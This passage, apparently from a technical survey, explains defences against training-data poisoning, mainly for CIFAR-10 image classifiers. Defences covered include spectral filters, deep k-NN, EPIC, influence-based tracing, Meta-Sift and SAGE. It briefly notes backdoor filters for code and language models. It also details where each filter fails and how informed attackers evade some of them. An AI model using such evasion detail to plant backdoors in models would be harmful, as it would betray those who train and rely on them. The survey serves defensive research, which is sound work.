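where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. More precisely, some threshold on the score then exists that fewer than a share $r$ of the clean images exceed and fewer than a share $r$ of the poisons fall below. If a tenth of the ships are poisons, the two means must be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart, and if a hundredth are, 24.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work with smaller gaps. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

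This calculation depends heavily on whether the poisons are shifted in the same direction. Suppose that the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction and that 500 of 5,000 ship images are poisons, each shifted by 8 units. If all the shifts point the same way, they add $0.1\times0.9\times64\approx5.8$ to the variance in that direction, so it becomes the top direction and the poisons get the highest scores. If they point in 500 perpendicular directions, each direction gains only about $64/5{,}000\approx0.013$. The top direction is then largely unrelated to the poisons, even though each one is shifted just as far.

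The filter did well on CIFAR-10 against the backdoors it was designed for. In one test, the attacker labelled 500 marked airplanes as birds. The filter missed only seven, and after retraining, the share of marked airplanes classified as birds fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Adding the marked airplanes had raised the largest singular value of the bird features by 35% and the next one by 8%. The filter also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one class to increase the natural variation within the class.

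The filter failed against backdoor poisons that have plausible labels and no visible mark. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) put 100 such poisons in a class of 800 images and ran the filter on that class. The filter flagged 135 images, but it caught none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair. The paper attributes this to how little the poisons' features differ from those of clean images.

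Triggerless poisons have no trigger in common, so whether their features shift in a common direction depends on the attack. Feature Collision moves every poison to the same place in feature space, next to the target, which makes the poisons easier for the filter to detect. Bullseye Polytope fixes only the mean of the poisons' features and lets the poisons spread around it, which raises their variance in other directions. Gradient matching does not directly constrain the features. Later work has mostly applied the filter to backdoors, including *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tunes it for models of source code.

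### Activation Clustering and SPECTRE

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes another backdoor defence, Activation Clustering. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for each sample. Independent component analysis reduces these outputs to fewer dimensions. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters, placing each sample with the nearer of two centres.

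This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender also needs a way to recognise a poisoned one. Chen and colleagues proposed three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves. A cluster smaller than the largest share the attacker could have poisoned is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. If it is above a threshold, which they put between 0.10 and 0.15, the smaller cluster is suspicious.
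- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the cluster and uses it to classify the removed samples. If more of them go to one particular other class than to their own, the cluster is suspicious.

In their tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means almost always separated the backdoor poisons from the clean samples. The method relies on poisons forming their own cluster, but Peri and colleagues note that Convex Polytope poisons, which surround the target, don't always do so. K-means may then split the ships along some natural division, such as sailing boats and freighters. The reclassification test should suit feature collisions, because a model that has not trained on the poisons would classify them as frogs. However, the test can help only if the clustering has already isolated the poisons.

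Hayase, Kong and colleagues published SPECTRE in 2021 to strengthen the spectral approach. According to *SAGE*, it first estimates each class's mean and covariance with robust statistics, which a few extreme samples can't distort much. It then whitens the features, rescaling them so that the clean images vary about equally in every direction. A shift in a direction where ships normally vary little now stands out. SPECTRE ranks the samples by a quantum entropy (QUE) score along the directions that stand out and removes those with the highest scores.

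If poisons don't share a direction, whitening can't create one. Even against backdoors, its results are uneven. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on an attack that plants a backdoor while compressing a dataset. SPECTRE separated the poisons on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy on a third dataset never exceeded 50%.

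### Deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues designed deep k-NN specifically for triggerless attacks. For each training sample, the filter finds the $k$ other samples with the nearest features and counts their labels. It keeps the sample only if

$$y_i\in\operatorname{mode}\{\,y_j : j\in N_k(i)\,\}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours, and the mode is the most common label among them. The filter keeps a sample if its label ties for most common. The defender chooses $k$ instead of a score threshold. The filter uses the labels, which are correct in a triggerless attack, and needs no verified clean samples.

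Koh and colleagues describe an older filter that ignores labels and removes samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A Feature Collision poison would pass this filter easily because it has many close neighbours among the frogs. Deep k-NN can remove the same poison only because those neighbours have a different label.

In a fine-tuning set like the one Peri and colleagues used, each of ten CIFAR-10 classes has 50 images, and five of the ships are poisons. If the poisons lie among the frogs and $k=50$, each poison's neighbours include at least 46 frogs and at most four other poisons. The filter removes the poison because "frog" is the most common label among its neighbours. A clean frog has at least 45 frogs among its neighbours, so it stays.

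A smaller $k$ could give the wrong answer. With $k=7$, a tightly packed group of poisons could give each one four "ship" votes and only three "frog" votes. In general, a poison can have up to $P-1$ other poisons as its nearest neighbours, so the frogs are sure to win only if

$$k-(P-1)>P-1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k>2(P-1)$$

Peri and colleagues give the slightly stricter rule $k>2P$. Both assume that the remaining neighbours are all frogs.

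That assumption fails if the attacker adds 70 poisons to the same set, which has only 50 frogs. If the poisons and frogs are evenly mixed, the 50 nearest neighbours of a poison are about 29 other poisons and 21 frogs, so the filter keeps it. A clean frog has neighbours in almost the same proportions, so the filter removes it, which makes the attack easier. A larger $k$ doesn't help, because even at $k=119$, which includes all 50 frogs, the vote is 69 to 50 for "ship".

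Aghakhani and colleagues observed both outcomes with Bullseye Polytope. The filter caught all the poisons once $k$ was about twice their number, but missed most of them when the poisons outnumbered the images in the target's class. In one test, stopping the attack completely required a $k$ above 150, and the filter then removed more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean.

They also found the filter less effective when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because the neighbours' votes may then be split among many labels. For example, suppose a poison's 20 nearest neighbours are 16 clean images and four other poisons labelled "ship". If no other label occurs more than three times, "ship" wins with four votes.

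### The original tests of deep k-NN

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on two attacks and counted only poison sets that had succeeded without a defence. For Feature Collision, they made 16 sets of 50 poisons and took the features from a small network they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. With $k=5{,}000$, the size of a class, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and stopped every attack. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images, or about 300 for every 50 poisons.

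The Convex Polytope experiment tested 102 sets of five poisons on eight network architectures, two of which the attacker had not used. With $k=50$, again the class size, the filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Losing about 21 clean images from each training set of 500 is noticeable, but average test accuracy was still 93.9%.

The Convex Polytope attack was fragile, which helped the filter. Removing a random tenth of the data stopped 33% of the attacks. That removes at least one of five poisons 41% of the time, so losing a single poison seems to have often broken the attack. A one-class SVM, a standard outlier detector, stopped only 30% when applied to each class separately.

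The best values of $k$ were between one and two times the number of images per class. The defence worked well at $k=10$, twice the number of poisons, but it reached 100% on all eight architectures only above $k=50$. If $k$ is too large, the filter can remove clean images. Once $k$ reaches 99, a frog's neighbours can include all 49 other frogs and all 50 images of a similar class, such as deer. The deer would then outnumber the other frogs by one, and the filter would remove the frog. Test accuracy fell slightly when $k$ exceeded twice the class size and sharply when it exceeded four times the class size.

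This advice lets a defender choose $k$ without knowing the number of poisons, but it relies on classes of similar size. Suppose there are only 20 frogs, and $k$ is 100. A poison's neighbours could then be all 20 frogs, four other poisons, 45 clean ships and 31 other images, so "ship" would win the vote. In the experiments, the defence became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than 70% as many images as the others. Peri and colleagues solved this by copying images from the smaller classes until all classes were the same size. In the example, copying would bring the number of frogs to 50, and "frog" would win by at least one vote.

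All these results depend on the poisons lying among another class in feature space. The team acknowledged that the filter may be less effective without such clustering. In both tests, the networks had learned their features before seeing any poisons. Shafahi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning can move a poison back among the ships, so the defender has to apply the filter before that happens.

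### Characteristic vectors

Deep k-NN uses only the features just before the final layer, whereas *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) uses information from layers throughout the network. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which adjust the outputs of other layers to a standard mean and variance. These outputs consist of channels, each of which records how strongly a certain pattern appears at each position in the image. For an image $x$ and batch-normalisation layer $l$, let $m_l(x)$ be the list of the channels' means over all positions and $v_l(x)$ the list of their variances. The image's characteristic vector contains both lists for every such layer.

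The filter also computes the same statistics over all the images with label $y$, which gives a centre for each class, with entries $m_l(X_y)$ and $v_l(X_y)$. The distance between an image and a class is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_l w_l\Big[q\,D\big(m_l(x),\,m_l(X_y)\big)+(1-q)\,D\big(v_l(x),\,v_l(X_y)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, $w_l$ is the weight of layer $l$, and $q$ sets the balance between means and variances. The filter finds the nearest class centre and removes the image if that class is not the one on its label. The defender doesn't have to guess the number of poisons or set a removal threshold, but does have to choose the weights.

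De Gaspari and colleagues argue that any successful attack must move its poisons towards the target's class at many depths of the network. To check this, they plotted 200 poisons and 200 clean images for each of the Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks. The poisons that failed had distances from the base-class centre that overlapped with those of clean images. The poisons that worked were clearly separate and lay among images of the target's class. Many Feature Collision poisons failed, but almost all the gradient matching poisons worked.

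If this holds generally, a filter doesn't need to catch every poison, because those it misses would do no harm. But the plots cover only one pair of classes, with ships as the base class and frogs as the target's, and one ResNet-18 pretrained on clean data. The paper defines a failed poison as one that doesn't affect the decision boundary, but it gives no procedure for deciding whether an individual poison has failed. This is a problem for Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, which compute their poisons to work together.

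The filter also computes its class centres from data that includes the poisons. In the two-feature example, with ordinary distances, the poison passes once poisons make up more than 38% of the images labelled "ship", because the ship centre is then closer to it than the frog centre is. In tests by De Gaspari and colleagues with 70 poisons and a 500-image set, the filter still stopped most attacks. The filter requires a pretrained network, so they leave training from scratch to future work.

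### Far from its own class, or close to another

A ship's distance from other ships is a poor predictor of whether it can affect how the model classifies a frog. The unusual ship at $(1, -2)$ has the highest sphere score in the table, but training on it makes the classifier more certain that the target is a frog. The poison is the only one of the four images closer to the frog centre than to the ship centre, so comparing the two distances finds it without removing a clean ship.

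Closeness to another class therefore matches the attack's requirements better, which explains why deep k-NN and characteristic vectors suit triggerless poisons better than filters that examine each class alone. But not every poison has to be closer to the other class. Two polytope poisons at $(0.4, 1.4)$ and $(-1.4, 0.6)$ also have the target at their midpoint. The second is closer to the frog centre, so a filter that compares distances to the centres removes it. The first is 1.52 from the ship centre and 1.98 from the frog centre, so the filter keeps it.

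A single training step on that one poison alone raises the target's score from $-0.5$ to $-0.02$, almost enough to change the label. In a linear layer, the effect of a sample labelled "ship" on the target depends on the classifier's error on that sample and on the inner product of the sample's features with the target's. This inner product, which the defender can't calculate without the target, is 1.2 for the remaining poison and 1.25 for an exact collision.

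## Filters that drop isolated gradients during training

Feature filters usually examine the data once, before the final model trains on it. EPIC (Effective Poison Identification; Yang et al., 2022) runs repeatedly during training and compares gradients instead of features. It is designed to remove only the poisons that make the attack succeed, which may be a small share of the total.

### How many poisons an attack needs

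Yang and colleagues call a subset of the poisons effective if the attack succeeds with that subset alone and fails without it. To find such subsets on CIFAR-10, they tried different combinations of 500 poisons and looked for the smallest one that made the attack succeed. About 8% of the poisons (40 images) were effective for gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, and about 90% (450 images) were effective for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning.

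They attribute the difference to the size of the gradient that the poisons have to match. In from-scratch training, this gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, about 11 million in a ResNet-18, and few base images can come close to matching it within the pixel limit. In transfer learning, only the final layer trains, and its gradient has about 5,000 entries, so most base images can be made to match it.

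The two percentages don't prove this explanation, because the tests used different attacks as well as different kinds of training. If 450 is the smallest number that works, removing any 51 of the Bullseye Polytope poisons would stop the attack. That could just mean that each poison contributes a little and the attack needs nearly all of them. The 8% is also a rough figure, because nobody can do a training run for every subset of 500 poisons, and the paper does not explain how the team chose the combinations it tried.

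Later work supports the main observation. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a different filter, which found 19.4% of the gradient matching poisons in CIFAR-10. Retraining without these poisons reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, while retraining without the other 80.6% left it at 100%. However, the filter also flagged roughly 2,800 clean images, which the team removed only in the first test, so the poisons may not account for the whole difference.

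### Why loss and confidence miss them

Yang and colleagues found that, at different points in training, effective poisons lay among images of their own class, among images of the target's class, or on the boundary. They were not the samples on which the model had the highest loss or the lowest confidence in the label. Filters that dropped these samples removed more clean images than EPIC did and still left effective poisons behind.

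A gradient contains information that the loss does not. With $\phi$ for a sample's features, $W$ for the final layer's weights, $p$ for the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ for the one-hot label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_\phi L=W^\top(p-e_y)$$

Suppose the model gives two ship photographs a 50% probability of "ship", and gives the other 50% to "frog" for the first photograph and "airplane" for the second. Both have a loss of 0.69 and the same confidence, but their gradients point in different directions. If the model often confuses clean ships with airplanes and rarely with frogs, only the first photograph has an unusual gradient.

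### Why the gradients drift apart

Yang and colleagues attribute the isolation to how the loss behaves around each base image. If the loss changes smoothly within the pixel limit, the attacker can move the image's gradient only part of the way towards the target's. The resulting poisons are ineffective, and their gradients are similar enough to form sizeable clusters within the base class. The effective poisons come from base images around which the loss changes sharply, so small pixel changes can bring their gradients much closer to the target's.

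During training, the gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their own class in different directions, because each poison began as a different photograph. Measured by cosine similarity, their gradients became more similar to the target's as training went on. After the first few epochs, but before the model began to misclassify the target, the poisons' gradients had little similarity to one another.

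This pattern is possible only if the poisons' gradients match the target's loosely. If two gradients each make an angle $\gamma$ with the target's, the angle between them is at most $2\gamma$, so their cosine is at least $2\cos^2\gamma-1$. For example, two poison gradients that each have a cosine of 0.9 with the target's must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. Two such gradients can be perpendicular only if their cosine with the target's is about 0.71 or less. Poisons that matched the target very closely would form a cluster, which EPIC is not designed to remove.

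### The algorithm

EPIC looks for isolated gradients with the help of medoids. A medoid is a sample chosen to represent the samples around it, much like a cluster centre, except that it must be one of the samples. The defender follows these steps:

1. Train on all the data for $K$ epochs, the warm-up.
2. Compute a short version of every sample's gradient.
3. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids.
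4. Assign every sample to the medoid in its class with the nearest gradient.
5. Remove each medoid that has no sample assigned to it except itself.
6. Train for $T$ more epochs on what remains, then return to step 2.

The short gradient in step 2 is the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, $W^\top(p-e_y)$, which takes hardly more computation than the loss. All samples in a class have the same $e_y$, so their short gradients differ only through the predicted probabilities. Two ships with equal probabilities but different features therefore get the same short gradient, although their full gradients differ. Yang and colleagues present the distance between short gradients as an upper bound, up to a constant, on the distance between full ones, but the bound fails for such a pair.

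In step 3, the best medoids are those that minimise the total distance from every sample to its nearest medoid. With $g_i$ for the gradient of sample $i$, $V_c$ for the samples in class $c$ and $m$ for the number of medoids, the problem is

$$\min_{S\subseteq V_c,\;|S|\le m}\;\sum_{i\in V_c}\;\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

Finding the exact set of medoids takes too long for large classes, so EPIC chooses them greedily. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the sample that most reduces the total.

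The following example has six images labelled "ship" and three medoids. The images A to E are clean, and F is a poison.

| Image | Gradient | Distance to B | Distance to nearer of B and E | Final medoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | B |
| B | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | B |
| C | $(0, 1)$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | B |
| D | $(4, 0)$ | 3 | 1 | E |
| E | $(4, 1)$ | 3.16 | 0 | E |
| F | $(2, 5)$ | 5.10 | 4.47 | F |
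| Total | | 13.67 | 7.88 | |

EPIC picks B first because the other gradients have the smallest total distance to it, 13.67. Adding E lowers the total to 7.88, more than any other choice would, and adding F then lowers it to 3.41. A and C are assigned to B, and D is assigned to E. No other gradient is assigned to F, so EPIC removes F.

The result depends on the number of medoids. With two medoids, F would join E's cluster and stay in the training set. With four, EPIC would also remove one of the clean images A, B and C.

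Yang and colleagues chose 10%, 20% or 30% of the data as medoids and called these versions EPIC-0.1, EPIC-0.2 and EPIC-0.3. With 10%, each CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images starts with 500 medoids. Versions with more medoids need a longer warm-up, so it lasted 10, 20 or 30 epochs. The filter then ran every ten epochs in 200-epoch training and every two in 40-epoch training.

Repeating the procedure helps because the poisons don't all become isolated at once. In a 200-epoch run against gradient matching, most of the effective poisons were alone in their clusters at epoch 10, and most of those still in the data were isolated by epoch 20. By epoch 80, the clean images had formed larger clusters. In transfer learning, the Bullseye Polytope poisons became isolated within the first two epochs.

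Filtering can start late in training and still stop most attacks. EPIC-0.3 left the poisons in the data for the first 30 epochs of a 40-epoch run, yet only 1% of attacks succeeded. The last ten epochs were evidently enough to undo most of the poisons' effect, so these attacks seem to need poisons in the data near the end of training.

### What the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on the training loss. It applies to plain gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ and assumes that, for some positive $\mu$,

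$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,L(\theta)$$

This means that the gradient can't become small while the loss is still high, so training can't stall early. Let $G$ be the largest size the gradient reaches and $\rho$ the most that dropping samples changes it. After $t$ steps,

$$L(\theta_t)\le(1-\eta\mu)^t\,L(\theta_0)+\frac{2\rho G-\rho^2}{2\mu}$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second accounts for the dropped samples and is zero if dropping them does not change the gradient. It can be large. If $\rho$ is a tenth of $G$, it equals 19% of the highest loss the assumptions allow, $G^2/2\mu$.

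The paper defines $\rho$ as the change in the gradient's length, which is not enough to guarantee the bound, because a gradient can reverse direction and keep its length. The bound holds for short enough steps if $\rho$ is instead the length of the difference between the two gradients. In the team's measurements, the gradient of the samples that EPIC kept was much closer to the full data's gradient than those of random subsets of the same size were.

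The theorem's loss is measured on the full training set, including the poisons. The bound limits how much EPIC can disturb ordinary training. It does not guarantee that EPIC removes any poisons, because a filter that removed only clean images could meet the same bound. It also does not guarantee that the model labels the target correctly or that test accuracy stays high.

### How well EPIC worked

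The case for EPIC as a defence therefore rests on its test results. These are the main ones for triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10 from the 2022 paper, with 1% of the data poisoned:

| Attack and training | Datasets | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 100 | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
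| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 100 | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision, transfer learning | 20 | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 20 | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

The from-scratch victims trained for 200 epochs and the transfer learning victims for 40. Feature Collision used its original soft penalty on pixel changes instead of a hard limit.

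EPIC stopped nearly every attack in transfer learning and fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy. It was also very effective when models were trained from scratch, but the error rate on test images rose from 5.05% to 9.74%. That is 469 more mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to protect one target. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacker's chosen error could do.

The defender can choose a milder version. In a separate set of 200-epoch results, EPIC-0.1 reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% with an accuracy of 92.50%, while EPIC-0.3 reduced the success rate to 0.7% with an accuracy of 87.05%. EPIC-0.1 looks like the better choice for most purposes, since the success rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

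EPIC-0.1, the milder version, is less reliable when the perturbation budget is larger. With a budget of 16/255, 20 datasets and 40 epochs, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 10% with EPIC-0.1 and never with EPIC-0.2. Yang and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet. EPIC-0.2 reduced successful attacks from four in ten to none, and accuracy fell from 61.80% to 57.50%.

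Yang and colleagues say the filter drops few clean images, but the fall in accuracy in from-scratch training suggests that some of those images were useful to the model.

### Removing outliers from each training step

A newer method discards unusual gradients at each step instead of removing samples for the rest of the run. It comes from distributed training, where a robust aggregator combines the participants' gradients while limiting the effect of false ones. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduces an aggregator called RandEigen and also applies it to ordinary training, with poisoned samples in place of dishonest participants.

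The paper justifies applying RandEigen to poisons by arguing that their gradients are outliers and much larger than those of clean samples. It illustrates this with gradients from one randomly chosen training step, which is weak evidence about the rest of the run.

### Working back from a suspected target

All these filters work without the target. A defender who does have it, for instance because a deployed model has made a suspicious mistake, can search for the training samples responsible. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, score each training sample $z$ by how well its gradient has aligned with that of the suspected target $\hat z$ during training:

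$$\text{GAS}(z,\hat z)=\sum_t\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\big(\nabla L(z;\theta_t),\,\nabla L(\hat z;\theta_t)\big)$$

The sum is over checkpoints saved during training, with weights $\theta_t$ and step sizes $\eta_t$, and $b$ is the batch size. The defender gives $\hat z$ the label that the finished model predicts. For a frog that the model misclassifies as a ship, the second gradient is the one a gradient matching attacker tried to imitate, so the defender measures nearly the same quantity that the attacker optimised.

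The cosine matters because earlier influence estimates used inner products, which give more weight to samples with large gradients and therefore high loss. But the model can learn to fit a group of similar poisons, so that each has a low loss even though together they control the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this by adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained networks labelled every new zero an airplane, so the added zeros were clearly responsible, but no standard estimate consistently ranked them among the five most influential samples. After they divided each gradient by its length, the zeros consistently took all five places.

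The full method, FIT, can also search for the target among inputs that the defender is worried about. Most inputs have many weak influences and few strong ones, whereas a target should have an unusual group of strong ones. FIT ranks the inputs by how unusual their strong influences are. It then removes the training samples with extreme influence scores for the most suspicious input, retrains the model, and repeats until that input's predicted label changes.

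Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method on Convex Polytope, with 50 poisons among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. The method usually ranked the true target first. In a separate test where the defender knew the target, the attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 0%. The stopping rule guarantees the 0%, so the amount of data removed is more informative. The method removed 65.1% of the poisons and only 0.02% of the clean images (about five), and accuracy did not change. They warn that the method may fail if poisons are very few, make up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or influence the target no more than clean samples do.

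Li and colleagues also start from one misclassified input, but they measure how each training sample's influence changes when they alter that input. They give the input a random label and flip, blur, rotate or recolour the image. A poison's influence should fall after nearly every alteration, while a clean sample's should show no clear pattern. Their filter removes the samples whose influence drops by more than a set amount under all or almost all the alterations.

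The filter stopped gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 16/255, but only 3.3% of the images it removed were poisons. Its score detected poisons worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of ranking) of 0.38, where guessing gives 0.5. Most poisons therefore looked less suspicious than a typical clean image. That would make sense if most of them were ineffective, although removing so many influential clean images may also have helped stop the attack.

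The team also tried starting from a known poison instead of the misclassified input. On CIFAR-10, this found only 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded every time. This fits the finding that effective poisons have little in common. On CIFAR-100, however, it found 84.0% of the poisons and stopped the attack, so the poisons there must have been more alike.

Two filters apply related ideas to text, though not to triggerless attacks on a single input. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks training samples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the top 20% to a second filter. This suits attacks that change a model's summaries in general, but a poison that affects only one input would have little influence on clean documents. *GradSentry* (2026) scores each sample by the spectrum of its gradient, without comparing it with other samples. In tests on backdoors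 in language models, it caught every poisoned sample, whether poisons made up 1% or 90% of the data. Such a filter can catch poisons that are not isolated, but only if each has an unusual gradient, and a triggerless poison is designed to imitate the gradient of an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

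## Filters that start from verified examples

Poisons can distort the class centres or features that most filters rely on. A defender who has some samples known to be clean can compare the rest against those instead. A defender can also use known poisons, which reveal the class the attacker is using and may resemble the other poisons. Either way, someone must first verify the known samples.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, proposed a filter that uses only clean samples but needs many of them. By default, the defender must verify 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. A generative network learns from these images and produces similar ones until the clean set is as large as the full training set. A second network then learns to score how well an image and its label fit this enlarged set. The defender removes every training sample that scores more than 1.96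 standard deviations below the average.

De-Pois's accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged above 0.9 over four kinds of attack. But half the images in one of the CIFAR-10 tests were poisons, while a real attack might poison 1%. If 1% of 50,000 images were poisons, a filter that classified 90% of both poisoned and clean images correctly would catch 450 of the 500 poisons and also discard nearly 5,000 clean images. *SAGE* reports that De-Pois's scores fall to about 0.7 when the defender has verified only 0.5% of the data. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) reports that an attacker who knows how the filter is built can get past it.

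### How well people can verify images

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can tell poisoned images from clean ones. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three annotators per set judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

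The annotators caught 91.67% of the images with wrong labels and 89.2% of the backdoor poisons with both a trigger and a wrong label. But they missed over 86% of the poisons in which the attacker had changed only the pixels and left the labels correct. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so inspection hardly helps against poisons with correct labels. If annotators with these error rates check 1,000 images, 100 of them such poisons, and discard what they flag, about 9.5% of the remaining images are still poisons.

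All five attacks that changed only pixels were backdoor attacks, so the study is indirect evidence about triggerless poisons. Triggerless poisons are probably no easier to spot, since they have no trigger and often a tighter limit on pixel changes. The study also used only CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and people may be better at spotting poisons in larger photographs.

### What happens when the clean set isn't clean

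An unnoticed poison in the clean set can do a lot of harm. Zeng and colleagues gave five defences a pure clean set and then one containing some poisons or wrong labels:

| Defence | Purpose | Bad samples in the clean set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find backdoor poisons | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% |
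| I-BAU | Remove a model's backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a model's backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Of the five methods tested in the paper, only I-BAU had a clean set that was less than 1% poisoned. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. MW-Net held up fairly well, losing about nine percentage points of accuracy when a fifth of its clean set had wrong labels. None of these tests used a triggerless attack. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that all five methods deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of poisons in the clean set, and *SAGE* repeats this.

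Even so, a defender can't assume that randomly drawn images are clean. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images will include at least one poisoned image 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 will include about ten.

### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, selects a clean set from the poisoned data without any verified examples. They reasoned that a model trained only on clean samples should have a high loss on poisons. The defender therefore looks for the split of the data $D$ that makes a model trained on one part, $B$, do as badly as possible on the rest:

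$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta^*(B),z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

$B$ must contain the same number of samples from each class and at least half the data, on the assumption that most samples are clean. This is a two-level problem like the attacker's, and just as impractical to solve exactly. Meta-Sift approximates it as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data for one epoch.
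2. In a second epoch, also train a small network that gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. A high weight means that the sample probably belongs in $B$.
3. Repeat from different random starts to get five such pairs of networks.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the samples, and average the weights from all five pairs.
5. Keep the samples with the highest weights in each class.

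Meta-Sift took about eight minutes to run on CIFAR-10. It selected 100 images per class under each of 12 attacks, and all of them were clean every time. In one of these attacks, Feature Collision, 10% of the dog images were poisoned, so a random selection of 100 dog images would have included about ten poisons. Meta-Sift also selected only clean images when 1% of the dog images were poisoned, but that test is easier, because a random selection of 100 would contain no poisons more than a third of the time. It began to select poisons when they made up half of a class.

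Feature Collision was the only triggerless attack in these tests. The method is well suited to detecting it because a network trained on clean data would probably have a high loss on its poisons. A high loss is less certain for gradient matching, whose poisons need not share the target's features.

Meta-Sift's selection was reliable only up to about 5% of the dataset, which is too little to train an accurate model. Meta-Sift therefore supplies the clean set for another defence, and the defences it was tested with were designed for backdoors or wrong labels.

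The team also tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers added noise to their poisons to give them a low loss on a clean model, or high weights from a copy of Meta-Sift's networks. All 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were still clean. But in the one test where the poisons had correct labels, the noise also cut the attack's success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so that test doesn't show whether poisons could evade Meta-Sift and still work.

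### Confusion Training

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) train a model on the poisoned data mixed with clean images that have random wrong labels, giving the mislabelled images more weight. The wrong labels change at every step, so the model can't memorise them. This training breaks the connection between what an image shows and its label, so the model stops predicting the correct labels of clean training samples. But the mislabelled images contain no triggers, so the model still connects the trigger with the attacker's label. The defender then removes the samples whose labels the model still predicts. The method uses 2,000 clean images by default, and with only 250 it sometimes removed more than 20% of the clean training data. A triggerless attack has no shared pattern for the model to rely on, so there is less reason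 to expect the model to keep predicting its poisons' labels.

### How SAGE uses confirmed poisons

*SAGE* introduces a filter of the same name that needs far fewer verified images, but some of them must be poisons. The standard CIFAR-10 setup uses 22 verified images from the poisoned training set: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the base class.

SAGE trains a feature extractor on other data and uses the verified images only for comparison. It doesn't train a classifier to separate poisons from clean images because 22 examples are too few, and the model would memorise them.

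The extractor, a ResNet-18 with two extra layers, turns each image into 256 features. The defender trains it on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs in 100 classes. At each step, the defender draws four groups of 200 images, each with two from every class. One group serves as the references, and the network predicts the labels of the other three from their similarity to these references. Each group serves as the references in turn. Because a prediction is correct only if the image is most similar to references of its own class, training teaches the extractor to give images of the same class similar features. Training takes about 30 minutes, and the defender can then use the extractor on other datasets without retraining it.

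To check a training image $i$, SAGE takes a weighted vote among the verified images, $G$:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

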